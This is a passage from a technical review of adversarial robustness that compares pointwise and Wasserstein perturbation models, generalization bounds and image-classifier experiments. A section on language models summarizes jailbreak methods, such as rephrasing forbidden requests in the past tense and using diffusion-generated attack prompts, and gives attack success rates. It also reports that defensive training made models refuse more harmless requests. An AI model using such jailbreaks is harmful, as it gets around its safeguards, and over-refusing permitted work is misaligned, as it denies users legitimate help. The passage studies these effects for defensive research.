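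It does so only if the norm product stays fixed as the network grows. With 96 layers, the product is 1 if each layer has norm 1, but about 9,400 if each has norm 1.1. Greater width can also increase the product. An $h\times h$ matrix whose entries all equal $c$ has norm $ch$, so doubling the width while keeping $c$ fixed doubles the layer's norm.

The bound also doesn't shrink as the sample grows. In the gap theorem, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the attack, which the adversary chooses independently of $n$. Chu describes the bound as trading the rate $1/\sqrt n$ for a budget of order $n^{-1/d}$, but the rate $n^{-1/d}$ applies to the concave complexity, where the radius has to cover sampling error.

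The confusion affects Chu's comparison for a network the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width and input dimension of 12,288, and a billion samples. Xiao and colleagues' factor is 8.13 without the diameter and the norms. Chu compares it with $n^{-1/d}\approx0.998$, which would take about $10^{3699}$ samples to fall to one half. Using a real attack budget makes the comparison more favourable to Chu at first. If the diameter is 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the norm products are equal, Xiao and colleagues' factor is 8.9 and Chu's is 0.1. Xiao and colleagues' factor becomes the smaller one after about 8 trillion samples and continues to fall.

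A smaller bound on the complexity gap still does not improve on the guarantee from the simplest argument. An attack raises the risk of an $L$-Lipschitz loss by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the gap between adversarial risks exceeds the ordinary gap by at most $L\varepsilon$. Chu's theorem and symmetrization give a bound of $2L\varepsilon$ instead. Both bounds are vacuous for losses between 0 and 1 once the norm product reaches $1/\varepsilon$.

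The decay with $n$ disappears in the last step of the gap theorem, which replaces every random sign by $+1$. Chu restores a factor of $1/\sqrt n$ when the increase in loss is the same at every training example. This holds for linear scores but not in general for ramp losses or networks. A cover keeps the decay without that condition. If $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $u$, their increases under attack differ by at most $2u$, and for $L$-Lipschitz losses the increases lie between 0 and $L\varepsilon$. The finite maximum used earlier then gives

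$$\mathfrak R_S(\Upsilon_\varepsilon)\le2u+L\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\log N(F,u)}{2n}}.$$

With ten parameters in a unit ball, $D=L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.0008 at $u=0.00002$, compared with $L\varepsilon=0.01$. Like the linear term in An and Gao's bound, it is of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ up to a logarithm. It does not require smooth losses, but it again depends on the number of parameters, through the covering number.

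In the second experiment, Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images against single-step gradient attacks, with ten runs at each budget. The difference between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply as depth increased from 2 to 6 layers or as width increased. This is consistent with the view that bounds with explicit depth and width factors are too pessimistic, but it is equally consistent with any other bound that is loose for large networks.

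In the same experiment, the gap was larger with 196 inputs than with 3,136. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the adversarial gap instead increased with the dimension. The two results need not conflict. Chu's input sizes correspond to images of 14 by 14 and 56 by 56 pixels, and enlarging an image adds pixels without adding information. It also increases the image's Euclidean length, so an $\ell_2$ attack of fixed size becomes relatively weaker.

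### The bounds side by side

In the table, "norm product" means the product of the layer norms, and $\kappa$ is the factor from the linear bounds. The network rows use the bounds in the forms quoted above.

| Bound | Main assumptions | Effect of the budget | Measure of the class | Dimension, depth and width | Rate in $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, linear: Yin and colleagues, Awasthi and colleagues | Bounded weights, Lipschitz loss | Linear in $\varepsilon$ | Rademacher, on the sample | $\kappa$ in the attack term | $n^{-1/2}$ |
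| Pointwise, deep networks: Xiao and colleagues | Bounded layer norms | Through $\mathrm{diam}+\varepsilon$ | Rademacher, on the sample | Norm product, $h\sqrt{K\log K}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Pointwise through $p=1$: Tu and colleagues | Bounded inputs and losses | Adds up to $L\varepsilon$ for $L$-Lipschitz losses | Entropy integral, whole space | Norm product and width | $n^{-1/2}$, but the budget term remains |
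| Wasserstein: Lee and Raginsky, Theorem 2 | Bounded space, $L$-Lipschitz losses | None for $p=1$, $\rho^{-(p-1)}$ for $p>1$ | Entropy integral, whole space | Through $C(F)$, $L$ and the diameter | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Wasserstein, small radius: An and Gao | Piecewise smooth losses, gradients not too small | Linear in $\rho$, plus a remainder | Rademacher, losses and gradient norms | Through both complexities | $n^{-1/2}$, but the remainder stays |
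| Complexity gap: Chu | Lipschitz layers | Linear in $\varepsilon$ | Largest average rise in loss on the sample | Norm product | None at fixed $\varepsilon$ |
| Concave complexity: Chu | Ball contains $P$ | Radius covers sampling error | Largest rise from any training example | Norm product, and $d$ in the rate | $n^{-1/d}$ |

For linear classifiers with an $\ell_\infty$ attack and a Euclidean limit on the weights, the attack term exceeds the ordinary complexity bound once $\varepsilon\sqrt d/2$ exceeds the root mean square Euclidean norm of the inputs. For images with 784 pixels and norm 28, this requires $\varepsilon>2$, which is more than the whole range of a pixel. For inputs with a million coordinates, most of them zero, and the same norm, it requires only $\varepsilon>0.056$.

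## Which perturbation model fits real attacks

A bound is useful only if the risk it controls resembles the harm that the learned model will face. The pointwise perturbation model assumes that an attacker chooses each input separately and must keep every change small to avoid notice. Leaving one image unchanged doesn't let the attacker make a larger change to another, because each image is judged separately.

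The Wasserstein model limits the average change across inputs. It suits an attacker who has a fixed amount of time or money and finds some inputs worth a large change. It also covers data that drift after training without an attack. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, explain that sharing the limit across images lets the attacker make slight changes to those near the decision boundary and larger changes to those farther away.

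Both risks are averages over examples, so neither describes an attacker who needs only one success, such as getting a single malicious file past a scanner.

### Two summaries of the same distances

For the plain error count with fixed labels, both models use the same information about a classifier, namely the distance $t_i$ from each example $i$ to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, with $t_i=0$ if the example is already misclassified. A pointwise attack of size $\varepsilon$ succeeds on every example with $t_i\le\varepsilon$. A Wasserstein adversary attacks examples in increasing order of $t_i$ until its budget runs out, as with the earlier discontinuous loss. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) credits this description, a fractional knapsack problem, to Ho-Nguyen and Wright.

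Suppose a classifier gets 10% of the examples wrong, and the distances of the other 90% are spread evenly between 0 and $4\varepsilon$.

| Adversary | Examples in error | Longest move |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, size $\varepsilon$ | 32.5% | $\varepsilon$ |
| Order 2, radius $\varepsilon$ | 63.4% | $2.4\varepsilon$ |
| Order 1, radius $\varepsilon$ | 77.1% | $3.0\varepsilon$ |

A pointwise attack of size $2.37\varepsilon$ would cause the same 63.4% error rate as the order-2 adversary. The order-2 adversary needs a radius of only $0.27\varepsilon$ to match a pointwise attack of size $\varepsilon$. Because the two attacks differ in strength at the same radius, lower accuracy under a Wasserstein attack does not by itself show that a model is especially vulnerable to distributional attacks.

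The pointwise error at every perturbation size determines the Wasserstein error at every order and radius. The choice between the models therefore matters most when someone has to pick a single budget or training has to minimize a single number.

### Four cases

| Case | What limits the change | Correct label | Distance and perception | Estimating the radius | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
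| Subtly altered image | A viewer's eye, image by image | Fixed | Fair for faint noise, poor for shifts | Testers choose it | Pointwise |
| Patch on a sign | The area that passes for dirt or a sticker | Fixed | Poor | From the size of the patch | Pointwise, with a limit on area |
| A few rewritten messages | The sender's time | Fixed while the message keeps its purpose | Poor | Roughly, from the cost of labour | Wasserstein, order 1 |
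| Changed camera | The hardware | Usually fixed | Irrelevant, since nobody has to be deceived | From photographs | Wasserstein, or pointwise if the change is uniform |

Someone who uploads a banned photograph to a site with an automatic filter and human moderators has to alter it enough to fool the filter without moderators noticing the change. This case fits both premises of the pointwise model. The usual limit of $8/255$ per pixel, about 3% of the brightness range, is a convention and isn't derived from data.

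The model's distance fits real attacks less well than its other parts do. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but along an edge between black and white it changes pixels by the full brightness range, which is 32 times the usual limit. Bai and colleagues mention work that replaces the norm with an approximate measure of how people see differences between images.

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign deliberately exceeds the usual limit on perturbation strength. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, a 5 by 5 pixel patch covers 2.4% of the area. It can change 75 colour values by up to 1 each, a Euclidean distance of up to about 8.7, whereas the standard Euclidean test allows 0.5. The attack is still pointwise, but it is more natural to limit the area of the change than its strength.

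A Wasserstein ball does contain this attack if the sign appears in few enough photographs. With $\rho=8/255$ and distance measured by the largest pixel change, an adversary can alter about 3% of all photographs by the full brightness range at $p=1$, and about 0.1% at $p=2$. At $p=2$, full-range changes can therefore raise the average error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which hides the harm if every car at that crossing misreads the sign. Both models also let the adversary choose a new change for each photograph, while the sticker stays the same at every angle and in all weather.

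The shared budget models a spammer well. Suppose a sender has 100 messages and one hour. Thirty messages would pass the filter after one minute of rewriting each, thirty after five minutes, and forty after twenty minutes. The sender spends half an hour on the first thirty and the other half hour on six of the five-minute messages, so 36 get through. No pointwise limit gives 36. A limit of one minute per message lets 30 through, and a limit of five minutes lets 60 through, which would take three hours of work.

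Minutes add up, so $p=1$ is the right order here. With $p=2$, a five-minute rewrite would count 25 times as much as a one-minute rewrite, although it takes the sender only five times as long. A sender cannot alter other people's legitimate mail, so changes to it should have infinite transport cost. The ball should also exclude rewrites so heavy that the message no longer sells anything, because it is then no longer spam and its correct label has changed.

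When a camera is replaced, the choice of perturbation model depends largely on how evenly the images change. If the new camera brightens every pixel by 0.05, the Wasserstein distance of every order is 0.05. A pointwise attack of size 0.05 also covers this change, and its robust risk is lower than that of a Wasserstein ball with the same radius. If the new camera changes the 1% of pictures taken at night by 0.5 and the rest by 0.01, the average change is about 0.015, but a pointwise limit must be 0.5 to cover every picture.

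The true distribution is also easier to estimate from a sample in a Wasserstein distance of finite order. In the earlier two-point example, where the true distribution puts half its mass at 1 but the sample puts only 49.5% there, the distance of order 1 between them is 0.005. At infinite order the distance is 1, as it is for almost every sample, because some mass has to cross the whole gap.

### Transport inside a single image

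In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) use the Wasserstein distance to compare individual images rather than data distributions. They treat the brightness of an image as mass on the pixel grid and measure how far that mass moves, so shifting a picture by one pixel is a small change. The limit applies to each image separately, which makes this a pointwise attack with a different distance $d$ between inputs.

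The covering-number theory applies to this distance. If each image is scaled to a total brightness of 1 and lengths are measured in pixel widths, brightness that moves to another pixel travels at least one pixel width, so a transport cost of $c$ moves at most $c$ of the brightness. The absolute pixel changes then sum to at most $2c$. A loss that is $L$-Lipschitz in that sum is therefore $2L$-Lipschitz in the transport distance, and the diameter for a grid of 32 by 32 pixels is $31\sqrt2\approx44$. This Lipschitz constant and diameter can be used directly in Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 2. Modeling an attacker who moves brightness within images and also shares a budget between them would involve two levels of transport, one inside the other.

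### Estimating the radius from unlabelled data

Lee and Raginsky describe a setting in which the learner can estimate the radius. The learner has $n$ labelled examples from a source distribution $P$ and $m$ unlabelled inputs from a target distribution $Q$. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the input distributions under $P$ and $Q$. An unknown transformation $T$, such as sensor drift or a change in how pictures are taken, turns source inputs into target inputs. The label probabilities at $T(x)$ under $Q$ are the same as those at $x$ under $P$.

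If $T$ is also invertible and is the cheapest way to move $\mu$ onto $\nu$, then

$$W_p(P,Q)=W_p(\mu,\nu).$$

Pairing $(X,Y)$ with $(T(X),Y)$ gives a coupling of $P$ and $Q$ whose transport cost is at most that of moving the inputs, so the left side is at most the right side. The left side cannot be smaller, because any coupling of $P$ and $Q$ also couples their inputs.

By the triangle inequality, $W_p(\mu,\nu)$ is at most the distance between the two samples of inputs plus the distance of each sample from its own distribution. A linear program computes the distance between the samples. For inputs in a bounded part of $\mathbb R^d$ with $d>2p$, a concentration inequality due to Fournier and Guillin bounds the other two distances. The estimated radius is

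$$\hat\rho=W_p(\mu_n,\nu_m)+\Big(\frac{\log(4C_a/\delta)}{C_b\,n}\Big)^{1/d}+\Big(\frac{\log(4C_a/\delta)}{C_b\,m}\Big)^{1/d},$$

where $C_a$ and $C_b$ depend on $p$, $d$ and the diameter. Lee and Raginsky print the exponent $p/d$ instead of $1/d$. For $p>1$ this cannot be right, since the margin would shrink faster than the sampling error it has to cover. Bai and colleagues quote the same inequality in a form that gives $1/d$.

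The learner then minimizes the robust risk on the labelled sample at radius $\hat\rho$. Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the ordinary excess risk of the result on the target distribution satisfies

$$R(Q,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R(Q,f)\le2L\hat\rho+\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48L\,\mathrm{diam}^p}{\sqrt n\,\hat\rho^{p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Theorem 4 is the bound for a shifted distribution that followed from Theorem 2, with an estimated radius instead of a known one. Unlike older results on domain adaptation, it includes neither the learned predictor's risk on the source domain nor a term for how much the best predictors on the two domains differ.

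The estimate comes from the same sample that trains the model, whereas Theorem 2 fixes the radius in advance. This causes no difficulty for $p=1$ because the limit $\lambda\le L$ is the same at every radius, so one deviation bound covers all radii, and the comparison can use the best hypothesis on $Q$, which does not depend on the sample.

Dimension is a greater obstacle, as it was for balls large enough to contain $P$. For colour images with 3,072 coordinates, the margin exceeds any realistic drift. Even if the inputs are reduced to five features and each sample has 10,000 examples, the two margins add up to about 0.32, ignoring constant factors.

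Nor does the theorem show that robust training handles drift better than ordinary training. Let $\tilde f$ minimize the ordinary risk on the sample, let $E$ be its excess risk on $P$, and let $f_Q$ be the best hypothesis on $Q$. For $L$-Lipschitz losses,

$$R(Q,\tilde f)\le R(P,\tilde f)+L\,W_1(P,Q)\le R(P,f_Q)+E+L\,W_1(P,Q)\le R(Q,f_Q)+E+2L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

The drift term is at most $2L\hat\rho$ whenever $\hat\rho$ is at least as large as the drift, and the standard bound on $E$ has a coefficient of 24 on $C(F)/\sqrt n$ and no term for $\lambda$. Ordinary training therefore has the better guarantee, and it does not require an estimate of the radius.

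A laboratory can bound $W_1(P,Q)$ more simply if it can photograph the same scenes with both cameras. The average distance between paired photographs estimates the expected distance under one coupling of $P$ and $Q$, which is at least $W_1(P,Q)$. With 1,000 independent pairs and a diameter of 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the average plus 0.039 is an upper bound on $W_1(P,Q)$ at 95% confidence, in any dimension. The bound holds even if the change of camera is not the optimal transport map.

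When that condition fails, unlabelled data may not reveal a drift at all. Suppose a classifier tells left-turn arrows from right-turn arrows, both kinds are equally common, and a new camera delivers mirror images. The distribution of images is unchanged, so $W_p(\mu,\nu)=0$. But every arrow now points the other way, so a classifier that was always correct is now always wrong. Mirroring is not the optimal transport map here, because leaving every image in place requires no movement.

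### Distributional attacks on networks trained for pointwise ones

Bai and colleagues point out that even authors who trained models with a Wasserstein adversary in mind had tested them with pointwise attacks. Their own attack follows from the same small-radius approximation that An and Gao use. At order 2, it moves each image in the direction of steepest rise by a distance

$$\rho\,\frac{\|\nabla f(z)\|}{\sqrt{\mathbf E\|\nabla f(Z)\|^2}},$$

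with the gradient measured in the dual norm. An image with twice the typical gradient moves twice as far. As the order goes to infinity, all images move by $\rho$, and the method becomes the standard fast gradient attack. The experiments repeat such steps 50 times and scale the changes back whenever they exceed the shared budget.

The choice of loss was decisive. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct label, often has large gradients on images the network already misclassifies, so an attack based on it wastes budget on those images. Bai and colleagues therefore used a "rectified" loss. For a correctly classified image, it depends on the ratio of the gap between the two highest scores to the gap between the highest and third-highest. Once an image is misclassified, the loss is constant.

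The table gives average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images for leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained against pointwise attacks.

| Attack | $\ell_\infty$, size $8/255$ | $\ell_2$, size $1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Order 2, unrectified score-gap loss | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Order 2, rectified loss | 45.5% | 61.7% |

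At the same radius, the order-2 adversary can make every perturbation the pointwise adversary can, so a classifier's true accuracy against it is never higher. The 79.0% shows how far an attack can fall short of the worst case when it allocates its budget poorly. The drop to 45.5% is real, but the earlier calculation with evenly spread distances suggests that any classifier would show a drop of this kind.

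Le and colleagues found that this attack could still do much more damage with the same budget, because it sends all of an image's mass to a single destination. Their method first collects candidate destinations for each image, including the original image. To find the others, it steps from each correctly classified image towards its strongest rival labels, up to a distance of $4\varepsilon$, and then repeatedly halves the last interval to land just across the decision boundary. A linear program then divides each image's mass among its candidates to cause as many errors as possible within the budget.

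They tested one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a clean accuracy of 84.6%, under $\ell_\infty$ changes with a budget of $8/255$. Its accuracy was 55.5% under AutoAttack and 46.7% under Bai and colleagues' order-2 attack. Running the older attack at two sizes, refining its outputs and using the linear program to divide the mass lowered accuracy to 31.4%. With the new candidate search, it was 25.2% at order 2 and 12.9% at order 1. Mean accuracy at order 2 was 29.5% over ten CIFAR-10 networks, 9.1% over four CIFAR-100 networks and 17.7% over four ImageNet networks, which were tested at half the budget.

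These figures are upper limits on the true accuracy, since a better search could find misclassified inputs closer to the original images. The losses also did not require large changes to the images. At order 2 the ResNet-18 lost 59.4 percentage points, and the budget implies that the root mean square change to the images that became misclassified was at most $1.3\varepsilon$, or about $10/255$. Many images that are still classified correctly in a test at $8/255$ must therefore be misclassified after a slightly larger change.

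### Ranking classifiers by a smooth loss

Under both perturbation models, training and covering-number bounds use smooth losses, but users care about errors. The main theorems of Le and colleagues address this mismatch. Theorem 1 shows that a loss must be a positive multiple of the error count, plus an amount that depends only on the label, for its robust risk to rank all classifiers in the same order as the robust error rate for every finite data set and every radius.

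If the loss varies among correct predictions, a classifier that is confidently right on most examples but wrong on a few can have a lower average loss than one that is barely right on every example.

Theorem 2 shows that a classifier with a robust error rate arbitrarily close to 1 can have a lower robust risk than one with no robust errors on the same data set. This can happen at any positive radius for cross-entropy and several other common losses.

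Two simple classifiers show the reversal on a ten-class problem where every example is a cat. Classifier A always gives "cat" a probability of 10.9% and each of the other nine labels 9.9%, so it is always right, with a cross-entropy of 2.22. Classifier B always gives "cat" 49% and "dog" 51%, so it is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. Both ignore their input, so an adversary who cannot change labels cannot affect either of them.

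Bounds on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy are still somewhat useful. Cross-entropy is at least $\log2\approx0.69$ on every error, so dividing the robust cross-entropy risk by $\log2$ gives an upper limit on the robust error rate. For classifier A the limit is 3.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

It is less clear how often this matters for trained networks. Le and colleagues compared eight networks with a reference network on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Under their attacks, one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference at all three orders tested. The more dramatic reversals in the paper come from single images chosen to show them.

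### Training for a shared budget

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, trained five RobustBench networks for up to 20 more passes each over the CIFAR-10 data against an order-2 attack with a budget of $8/255$. The objective is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack. The budget covers the whole data set, so they set each small batch's share by comparing the batch's gradients with those of a random tenth of the training data.

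| Network and its extra training data | Clean accuracy | Under pointwise attack | Under order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| B, none | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| C, external images | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| D, 20 million synthetic images | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| E, 20 million synthetic images | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

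For all five networks, accuracy rose under the order-2 attack but fell on clean images. The abstract describes pointwise robustness as maintained, but it fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three networks that had originally trained on extra data. The paper suggests fine-tuning on only the original 50,000 images as a possible cause. The test attack was the same kind as the training attack and weaker than the one Le and colleagues later developed, so the gains might shrink under a stronger attack.

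### Language models

Choosing a distance is harder for text. Rephrasing a forbidden request in the past tense or translating it changes almost every word but keeps the meaning. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that adversarial training misses such prompts because it protects only small neighbourhoods around a fixed set of examples.

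Hu and colleagues' method is "distributional" in a different sense from the Wasserstein ball. A diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to suit a given answer, writes 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in a training set. They add the 16 most effective to the training data. Training then perturbs the numerical representations of the words in these prompts, as in pointwise adversarial training. They put no limit on the size of these perturbations and control the attack only through its number of steps, so that they have fewer settings to tune.

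Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion were tested on 100 harmful behaviours, using five kinds of attack. At least one attack succeeded on 36% of the behaviours for Llama, compared with 77% for the next best method, and on 18% for Qwen, compared with 75%.

Most of this improvement is against one attack, which generates prompts with the same diffusion method that supplied the training data. Its success rate on Llama fell from 77% to 32%. The other four attacks succeeded on at most 8% of the behaviours under either training method. The experiment does show that both parts of the training are necessary. Without the perturbations, an attack that tries many random variants of a prompt succeeded on 88% of the behaviours, compared with none under the full method.

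The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Compliance with such requests fell from 66% to 46% for Llama and from 75% to 46% for Qwen. Some of the older training methods lowered compliance by similar amounts.

Wasserstein balls are also used in the part of language-model training where models learn from people's choices between two answers. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says later preferences may differ from the training data because annotators disagree, the sample of annotators may be biased, and tastes change over time. In these cases the correct label changes, so a perturbation model that keeps labels fixed is the wrong one.

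*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts two ways to model the shift. A ball in Kullback–Leibler divergence only reweights the recorded choices, while a Wasserstein ball also moves them to nearby ones. The paper warns that the transport cost may not reflect what people consider similar. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler version, citing its tractability.

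Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and only 40% of a later group do. The divergence between the two groups is just 0.08. If reversing a preference counts as a distance of 1, the order-1 Wasserstein distance is 0.2, and a ball of that radius also contains many changes unrelated to the mix of annotators. Reweighting suits this case better, but it cannot represent topics that appear only after training. A Wasserstein ball is better for those if its distance treats related topics as close.

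### The pointwise model as a test standard

Defenders of the pointwise model can reply that it is a test of the classifier and was never meant to describe attackers. On this view, a classifier has a defect if an imperceptible change to the input alters its answer, whether or not anyone exploits it, and a common limit such as $8/255$ lets researchers compare networks.

The reply matters in practice because a pointwise test judges each image separately, and each failure comes with an altered image that anyone can inspect. Under a shared budget, the result for one image depends on the others in the test set. For example, the classifier with evenly spread distances had 63.4% of its examples in error at order 2. If we add an equal number of examples that no attack can reach, the adversary has twice the budget for the original examples. Their error rate rises to 77.2%, although neither they nor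 the classifier have changed, while their pointwise error stays at 32.5%.

Bai and colleagues' fine-tuning results partly support the reply. Before the extra training, the pointwise attack and the order-2 attack ranked the five networks in the same order, so the simpler pointwise test would have been enough to choose between them. After it, the rankings differed. Network C was ahead of network B under the pointwise attack, by 63.4% to 62.1%, but behind it under the order-2 attack, by 52.1% to 53.4%. Networks D and E also changed places. Once developers train for a shared budget, they can no longer use a pointwise score at a single size to identify the network that best withstands a shared-budget attack.

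A good score also does not show that a system is safe from the spammer or the sticker, whose changes exceed the limit. Testing at several perturbation sizes would partly address this weakness and still give a separate verdict on each image. If the test counts errors and uses the right distance, the resulting curve of errors against perturbation size also determines what an attacker with a budget shared across images could achieve.
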